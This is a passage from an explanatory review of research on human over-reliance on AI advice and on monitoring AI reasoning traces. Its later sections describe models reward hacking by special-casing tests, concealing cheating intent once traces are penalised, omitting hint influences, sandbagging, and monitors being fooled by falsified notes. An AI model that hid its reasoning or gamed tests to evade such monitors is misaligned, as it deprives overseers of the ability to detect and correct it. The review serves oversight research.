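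Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Other experiments suggest that feedback had the larger effect. It made a large difference in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, which did not pay for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy without giving feedback, and this made only a small difference. In their second experiment, payment raised correct answers among people with AI advice from 10% to 17%, and people asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. At the reported rates, an average participant would still have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it, but nothing by declining every question.

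In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of bonus pay in a much larger experiment. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers controlled the figures themselves. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that a preference for mental shortcuts contributes to automation bias.

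This result applies to the design of review tools. If approving an AI agent's change takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, reviewers have an incentive to approve. A fairer design would require the same effort for either decision.

Beck and colleagues also surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task, and these predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

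Time pressure also makes people less likely to correct a wrong AI answer. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, those who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer overruled it and found the right one 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit. A reviewer with a long queue is under similar pressure.

### Rejecting good advice

Other experiments have found people relying on AI too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate, and their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. Participants who had reason to worry about how using the AI would make them look followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 78.2% rather than 80.9%. Both groups would have been more accurate if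 they had always followed the AI.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is whatever using the tool is worth to the bidder.

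| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a try, if the tool keeps the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants undervalued the most reliable tool the most. They had to write their own prompts, which could fail for other reasons, so the true values were probably lower than the middle column shows. That might explain the low bids, but it doesn't fully explain why they varied so little between tools. The value of a try fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, while the average bid fell by 6 cents. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. It leads people to rely too little on good systems and makes them too willing to use bad ones.

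Like the correct prescribing alerts, these findings are a reason not to warn people off AI altogether. But Shaw cautions in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about his research with Nave, that chatbots differ from the experts people have always deferred to. An expert covers one field and shows signs of doubt, whereas a chatbot answers on any subject and rarely indicates that a subject is beyond it.

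### Fewer errors, but less often noticed

If people check a system less as it improves, whether more errors get through in total depends on how much it improves. Suppose a model gives *N* answers, a fraction *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers accept a fraction *a* of the wrong ones. Then

errors that get through = *N* × *e* × *a*

With feedback, Jones and colleagues found acceptance rates of 21% for a model with a bad record and 67% for one with a good record. This illustration applies those rates to 1,000 answers.

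| | Wrong answers | Share accepted | Errors that get through | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 21% | 21 | 79 |
| Much better model | 20 | 67% | 13 | 7 |
| Somewhat better model | 40 | 67% | 27 | 13 |

The much better model makes one-fifth as many errors as the old one, and fewer of them reach the user, even though reviewers miss two-thirds of its errors and only one-fifth of the old model's. The somewhat better model makes less than half as many errors as the old one, but more of them reach the user. At these acceptance rates, a new model has to make fewer than about 31 errors per thousand answers for the user to benefit.

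The effect is probably weaker in practice, because the two rates come from models that had always been right or always been wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students were unsure of the final answer, 71% accepted a wrong answer from a model that had been right half the time, and 96% accepted one from a model that had always been right. At those rates, cutting a model's errors by a little over a quarter is enough to reduce the number of wrong answers people accept. Most real improvements in accuracy probably cut errors by more than that.

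The last column matters more for oversight. Reviewers catch 79 errors per thousand answers from the old model and only 7 from the much better one. The user is safer with the better model, but almost all of that safety comes from the model's reliability. If the model started to fail on a new kind of task, reviewers used to its good record would struggle to notice, at least until somebody told them about the failures.

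### Human review as a safeguard

None of these percentages estimates how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use. The experimenters set the error rates. Shaw and Nave made about half of the answers wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues made nearly all of them wrong. Participants had little at stake beyond a few cents or course credit, and most were students or people recruited online. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary use. People may check more carefully when a mistake could get them fired, but they may also check less when errors are rare.

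The experiments suggest that a common way of estimating errors after review is too optimistic, because reviewers see the model's answer first and tend to adopt it. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 case out of 20, and a person working alone is wrong in 1 out of 10. A company that assumed these mistakes were independent might multiply the two rates and expect only 1 case in 200 to go wrong. But if reviewers accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, about 1 case in 27 would go wrong. Review would still remove some errors, but far fewer than the company expected.

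Feedback is the most promising remedy in these experiments, but it requires someone to know the right answer, which is hardest where oversight matters most. Companies could provide some feedback by adding known errors to the review queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed. This would keep reviewers alert to errors like the planted ones, but would help less with kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

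### Whether experts do better

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

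Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The flawed set had errors in only half of the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, first-choice accuracy fell by nearly 29 points on the cases with errors. Twenty hours of training evidently did not fully protect these physicians from the flawed advice. However, the comparison group had correct AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than working without AI.

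Older research gives more reason for optimism about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing tasks like their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also tested experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that the crowdworkers had no incentive to check the AI's answers. That may be part of the explanation, but bonuses had only a weak effect in the newer experiments, which suggests that knowledge of the subject also matters.

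Jones and colleagues found that students who rated their expertise in a subject higher were no harder to persuade about it. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

One way to change what experts see is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced total harm but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has. The clinicians may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the medical students did when the prescribing software failed to flag a dangerous drug.

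The acceptance rates in these experiments could be too high or too low for people who oversee advanced AI agents, because their job differs from the participants'. A safety auditor can run new tests, spend days on one case, consult colleagues and start by assuming that something is wrong, all of which should help. But the auditor may have to judge work that is harder than anything they could do alone. Every participant faced questions that a knowledgeable person could settle, and none of the experiments described here tested experts on work beyond their own ability.

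## Experiments on people: what seeing the AI's reasoning does to trust

A reviewer who could not do a task alone might still be able to judge the AI's work by reading its reasoning, since a gap or contradiction could reveal a mistake. But the reasoning might also just be more persuasive text, and the reviewer would then over-trust both the reasoning and the answer.

### Exam problems beyond the reader's ability

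Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about the problems, but most could not solve them. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

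Five groups of 25 people saw different material:

- the answer alone;
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users;
- the answer and an argument that it was correct, which another model wrote afterwards;
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards.

The main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were in fact wrong:

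false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

False trust depends on more than the rate at which people accept wrong answers. It also falls when people accept more right answers or when the AI is wrong less often. People who saw the trace had a false trust of 42%, but if R1 had been wrong only 5% of the time, the same behaviour would have given about 4%.

Accuracy and recall are enough to work out how many wrong answers people accepted. Recall here is the share of right answers that they accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected, so

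wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. Palod and colleagues also report the rate directly in a table, and those figures differ from the derived ones by about one percentage point.

| Shown with the answer | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
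| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's abstract calls traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", and says that only arguments on both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results support a weaker claim. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so they were as accurate as people who saw both sides. Although the paper's introduction states that traces and explanations significantly increased false trust, it was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to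 judge an answer on its own. If so, participants must have learned something useful from the explanations.

The sample was also small. Each rate for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. No format differed from the answer alone by more than 8 points. People accepted right answers about 15 points more often when they saw a trace, which is barely enough to distinguish from chance.

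The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model wrote that argument after R1 had finished, so it could not have recorded what R1 did. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, yet their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). A trace that makes no sense to the reader may be a useful warning, and making it clearer could remove that warning without improving the answer.

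### Agreeing with the verdict and missing the flaw

*Critical or Compliant* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how people judge a model's reasoning about moral questions, on which they often have their own opinions. The researchers showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the step-by-step reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an essential step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

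| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), and people who agreed were less likely to report an error. A contradiction or an invented detail in the reasoning still lowered trust by about a point. The correlation does not establish whether agreement or trust came first. Some people may have stopped reading critically because they liked the verdict, and others may have come to disagree with it because they noticed an error.

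Missing steps were the hardest to notice. When a step was missing, 39% of people reported an error, but 16% reported one even when the reasoning was sound, so the missing step itself accounts for only about 24 points. Park and colleagues also asked participants directly whether there was an error. Chatbot users aren't asked this, so they probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use. Confident wording made participants less likely to report errors but did not change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

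### Knowing something that the AI does not

A reviewer sometimes has information that the AI lacks, which should make it easier to overrule the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. In each round, participants predicted whether the company would hire a candidate, saw an AI's recommendation and then predicted again. In the first 20 rounds, both they and the AI saw the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

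In those last rounds, people who saw only a message that the AI was thinking agreed with its recommendation 77.3% of the time. Those who saw a short version of its reasoning agreed 81.3% of the time, and those who saw a long version agreed 81.7%. People agreed with the AI more often after reading reasoning they knew had left out the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

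Chen and colleagues also found that the personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, but by only 15.0 points with the long version. This comparison probably overstates the harm, because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was sensible, which left them less to gain in the last 20.

### Making traces easier to read

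Raw traces can run to thousands of words, so people may miss errors in them. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tool that divides a trace into labelled phases, with summaries that open to show the original text. They tested two layouts and the plain text on 18 people. Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy when they used the tool, and 17 of the 18 preferred it.

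The tool did not improve participants' judgement of whether the answer was correct. Seventeen people judged correctly with the plain trace, compared with 16 and 17 with the two layouts. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. One was to work out how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The study therefore provides evidence about comprehension but hardly any about over-trust.

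A harder test suggests that the right format depends on the task. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned an AI's reasoning into argument maps, in which boxes contain claims and lines mark support or objection. The 204 participants answered 15 questions, read the AI's reasoning, which supported the wrong answer in five cases, and then answered again. About half saw maps, and the rest saw the same content as text.

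On verbal logic puzzles, people with maps followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often, and 20 points less often on the hard puzzles. But on visual pattern puzzles, people with maps rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often and corrected the AI's errors 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that a map can lay out the steps of a logical argument but draws attention away from the picture in a visual puzzle.

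Participants were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, where maps led to worse results. Choosing a format based on user satisfaction would therefore have meant picking the less effective one for both kinds of puzzle.

### Remedies that improve discrimination

A good remedy for over-trust widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. This gap measures discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A remedy that lowers both rates equally makes people more suspicious without improving their discrimination.

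Some of the best evidence supports showing people sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Adding links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67% to 73%. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers to 83% and of right ones to 78%. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

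These links led to real and mostly accurate pages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Those who opened one were right more often when the AI was wrong (37% compared with 24%), though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, but they still accepted most such answers. One wrong answer in the experiment was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, though its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations like this one, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

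Showing people arguments on both sides also reduced over-trust in an earlier experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check claims written to be hard to verify. People who read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides relied on it less when it was wrong than people who read a one-sided explanation, but they were no more accurate than people who read Wikipedia passages. One of the two arguments must defend a falsehood, though. When asked to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT objected that Neptune has 14, which supports the claim.

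One-sided explanations saved time in this experiment, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages. Overall accuracy was almost identical, but the errors fell differently:

| | Explanation was right | Explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

At these rates, explanations give better overall accuracy than passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. A reviewer whose job is to catch the model's errors would still do better with the passages, because on claims the model got wrong, people were less accurate with explanations than with no help.

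Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar advantage for evidence over argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they asked people to check the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about. Showing people search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. When the AI rated the easier sentences and people with evidence rated the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the evidence stopped helping once the raters had practice, and the forms of help that steered them most became harmful.

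Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but a lot of it remains. The hiring managers had decided first, and the AI's reasoning still influenced them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants also gave their own answers to difficult questions from the American law-school admission test before seeing any AI advice. A quarter of them saw the AI's ordinary advice, and when it was wrong and contradicted their first answer, they followed it 56% of the time.

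Bo and colleagues gave the other participants one of three altered versions of the advice: one with a reminder to verify it, one that highlighted words the model had been uncertain about, or one in which the model argued for an answer without stating it. The table compares these changes with providing sources and two-sided arguments. Its figures for Bo and colleagues' study cover only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

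| Remedy | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |
| Reminder to verify | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% |

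Highlighting led people away from nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. Leaving the answer unstated looks better, but the improvement in discrimination could be due to chance. The reminder significantly improved discrimination on the law-school questions but not on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. A reminder attached to every answer may also stop working once people get used to it.

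Warnings can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, people who saw more detailed risk messages were generally less comfortable relying on a language model instead of a search engine than people who saw a generic disclaimer. Explaining how the model works had no significant effect on trust or on confidence in decisions.

Specific warnings seem more useful than general ones. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowdworkers to compare pairs of AI answers, one better than the other. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes, and in 165 of 300 with truthful notes about sources or missing aspects of the topic. In the other 135, they preferred the weaker answer or saw no difference, even though the notes on the weaker answers were blunt (for example, that the answer had no traceable origin).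 Producing such notes requires a system that can tell when its own answer lacks support.

Sources, retrieved passages and truthful notes help readers more reliably than a longer or clearer version of the AI's argument, perhaps because they give readers something to check the argument against.

### Specialists and interpretability tools

Engineers who examine a model's internals can over-trust the tools that display them. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists relied too much on interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand machine-learning models. Jain and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that confidence scores and explanations based on input features do not reliably improve people's calibration and can worsen over-reliance.

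That study predates today's language models, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on people who use probes or activation verbalizers. Verbalizers are probably riskier because they produce fluent descriptions that can be wrong. A probe gives only a score, with no explanation to persuade the reader, though the score can look more precise than it is.

Researchers could settle this by planting known faults in several models and asking specialists to find them. Some specialists would work without a tool, some with accurate descriptions of the activations, and some with false ones. If specialists with false descriptions missed more faults than those without a tool, the tool would be causing over-trust. Until someone runs such a test, a probe's accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence of how well an auditor who uses it will do.

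### Traces for users or for monitors

These experiments suggest that a trace may be more useful as input to a monitor than as reassurance for a user. A monitor can process every trace in full, which few people would do, and monitors that read traces have outperformed those that saw only actions. The case for hiding traces from users is weaker, because participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged answers somewhat better with a trace than without one, and users with the expertise to check the steps should gain more.

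AI monitors share some weaknesses with human readers. Park and colleagues gave AI models their examples of flawed moral reasoning. The models detected contradictions and made-up details with high accuracy but were far less reliable at finding missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models had produced without interference. A human reviewer working with an AI monitor would therefore still miss many of these gaps.

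A monitor may also accept false reassurance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had AI models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program, and falsified some of the notes. When notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, the share of real flaws the models detected was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely listed a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. A coding agent's written claim that it has tested everything is a similar reassurance, so a trace monitor might accept that too.

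Instructions to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes were false before it gave a verdict. When the notes contained false reassurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

A trace monitor could work the same way when the agent's claims can be compared with a record, for instance by checking whether a test exists and whether it ran. An agent's account of why it made a change is harder to verify, because the code and logs record only what it did.

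## Experiments on models: what the written reasoning reveals and leaves out

Researchers measure how much a reasoning trace adds to the record of an agent's actions by giving the same cases to two monitors, only one of which can read the trace.

### How a trace monitor works

In the earlier example of the coding agent that special-cased its tests, software records the company's request, the agent's trace, every command it runs and its final report. The developer decides how much of this record the monitor sees. An actions-only monitor gets the commands, the changed code and the report. A trace monitor gets the trace, either alone or with everything else.

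The monitor is usually a language model, so its instructions are ordinary text. They describe the behaviour to look for, such as making tests pass without fixing the code. They also ask for a score, perhaps from 0 to 10, and the passages that justify it. The instructions can also be broader. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. If the score passes a threshold, the software can stop the agent or alert a person.

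Both monitors should use the same model, cases and question, so that any difference in their results comes from the trace. The experimenters also need an independent way to tell which cases are bad, such as inspecting the code for special-cased tests.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released OpenAI's code for a measure called g-mean², which combines the two kinds of mistake a monitor can make. In its basic form,

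g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

where the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Flagging cases at random gives 0.25 at most. If an actions-only monitor catches 60% of bad cases, a trace monitor catches 90%, and both leave 95% of harmless cases alone, they score 0.57 and about 0.86. Like AUROC, the measure takes no account of how rare the bad cases are.

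### Why long calculations need written steps

The strongest reason to expect a trace to be informative is that the model has to write down intermediate results when a calculation is too long for one pass through its layers. In the usual design, no result travels back to an earlier layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it chooses the next token. The written result then enters the bottom layer as new input, which lets the model continue the calculation.

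Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the model can complete 50 such steps in one pass through its layers. The model needs 20 passes, so it must write something down at least 19 times before it can answer, unless it has learned a shortcut. Making each layer larger would let the model do more calculations in parallel, but it would not reduce the number of steps that must be done in order.

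*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that argued for searching traces, distinguishes this need to reason in writing from a tendency to do so. On easier tasks, models often write out steps they don't need to, and further training can change this tendency.

The argument from necessity shows that the written reasoning must carry part of a long calculation, but not that it must include the reason for the calculation or that anyone else can understand it. The argument also applies only to misbehaviour that takes a lot of working out. An elaborate fraud might need pages of planning, some of which would have to be written down, but a capable model may be able to return the value a test expects without writing anything first.

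Schulz (2025) builds a safety case on this argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one has two parts:

1. The model has no dangerous capabilities when it works without a trace.
2. A monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the trace makes possible.

Developers can test whether a model needs written reasoning for a task by making it answer immediately. It is harder to show that a monitor would understand that reasoning. Schulz considers two threats to monitoring written reasoning. Models might reason in activations instead of words, or their written reasoning might stop meaning what it appears to mean.

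### Two experiments from 2025

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned during training to pass programming tests without writing the code they were meant to check. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for this cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's written reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. A weaker model could therefore oversee a stronger one, at least while the stronger one wrote openly about what it was doing.

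Baker and colleagues then tried penalising the model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it continued to cheat but its traces stopped revealing the intention. The form of the reward explains why this can happen:

reward = score on the task − penalty if the monitor flags the trace

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward. If a model is penalised when a monitor finds cheating in its written reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating is the easier way to get a high score, training will still reinforce it. The monitor then detects less cheating while the model cheats as much as before, so developers who train a model against a monitor can no longer treat that monitor as independent evidence of the model's behaviour.

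Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

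These results look very different from the 95% in the OpenAI experiment, but the tasks were different too. The programming tasks took many steps, and the cheating was part of the plan the model was working out. Following a hint takes almost no calculation, so the model had no need to write about it. Together, the experiments suggest that long plans appear in traces more reliably than small influences do. A small influence can still matter, for example if an applicant's name sways a model screening job applications.

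### Whether a trace has to be faithful

The hint experiment supports a common objection to trace monitoring, that a trace need not mean what it appears to mean. Training usually rewards a model for reaching the right answer, and nobody checks that each sentence of the trace corresponds to a calculation in the model's layers. A model may therefore reach an answer by one method and write out a tidy derivation that uses another, or write "let me double-check" without checking anything.

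Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor only has to predict the property it is meant to detect, and doesn't need a fully faithful trace to do so. In their example, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not fully faithful because it leaves out a step, but a monitor that can do arithmetic can still follow it. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

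Written reasoning can help a monitor detect bad behaviour even if it played no part in the agent's decision. Suppose agents that special-case tests often write about "expected values", and agents that repair the function rarely do. The phrase then helps the monitor detect special-casing. But someone has to keep checking that the connection holds, because a new round of training could change how a model writes without changing what it does. The monitor would then become less accurate without anyone noticing. A phrase that only predicts behaviour is also less useful after an incident, when investigators want to know what caused the behaviour.

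When a monitor finds nothing wrong in a reasoning trace, that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect cheating. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of its tasks, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

| Share of cheating that the monitor catches | Chance of cheating if it flags the trace | Chance of cheating if it passes the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 0.1% |
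| 25% | 11% | 0.8% |

The second row uses the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints. An alarm from that monitor would still be well worth investigating, since it raises the probability of cheating elevenfold. A pass would mean very little, because it lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.8%.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the study in which trace monitors did better than actions-only monitors. The tests are of three kinds:

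- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with more than one route to the answer, including competition mathematics, and ask which route the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask whether the result has some property, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task that it couldn't solve honestly.

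Intervention tests require some care, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. The experimenters run each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 6 of the first 30 runs and 24 of the second 30:

effect of the hint = 24/30 − 6/30 = 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points

The hint then accounts for 60/80, or three-quarters, of the hinted answers in the second set. It would be unfair to penalize the monitor for finding no influence in the other quarter.

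Even a hint that does nothing will appear, by chance, to affect nearly half of the problems. The monitor has nothing to find in those cases, but they still count as misses.

Guan and colleagues split the 30 runs in each condition into groups of 18 and 12, because using the same runs to select problems and to score them would favour problems where the hint appeared to work by luck. They include a problem only if the effect measured in the groups of 18 is more than 1.96 times its standard error, an estimate of how much the effect varies by chance. A rise from 3 hinted answers in 18 to 12 in 18 would be large enough, but a rise from 6 to 9 would not. They then calculate the score from the groups of 12.

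This correction overturned an apparent finding that a monitor's scores for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, fell late in a model's training. By then the prompts hardly made the model sandbag any more, and many of the supposed cases were ordinary mistakes. From about the 600th training step, fewer than 10% of the problems showed a reliable effect, so the researchers now treat those scores as too unreliable to report. A falling monitorability score can therefore mean that the model misbehaves less, and researchers need to rule this out before concluding that its traces have become less informative.

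### Control over the written reasoning

Another test measures how well a model can control what it writes in its trace. Researchers give it a problem and an instruction about the trace, such as to leave out certain content, and count how often it both follows the instruction and keeps working on the problem. A low controllability score is reassuring, since a model that can't shape its trace when asked probably can't do so for its own purposes.

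Models scored low on the controllability tests that OpenAI released in March 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers did not know why, and they cautioned that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability. A developer could still damage the reasoning traces by training on them directly, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, had a low score of 16.1%, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast, which cites OpenAI's documentation.

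UK AISI found a similar trend across developers. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December results, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces, but still have trouble doing so when a trace runs to tens of thousands of words.

Length might matter so much because long tasks give a monitor many more chances to notice something. If a model had a 10% chance of slipping in every thousand words, it would get through a thousand-word trace without a slip 90% of the time, but through a 30,000-word trace only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Real slips are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

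These tests measure models' ability to shape their reasoning traces when explicitly told to. UK AISI has no figures for how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

### Solving hard problems without writing

The argument from necessity depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and this has changed quickly. UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested earlier got past problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates for a person, and the model answers much faster.

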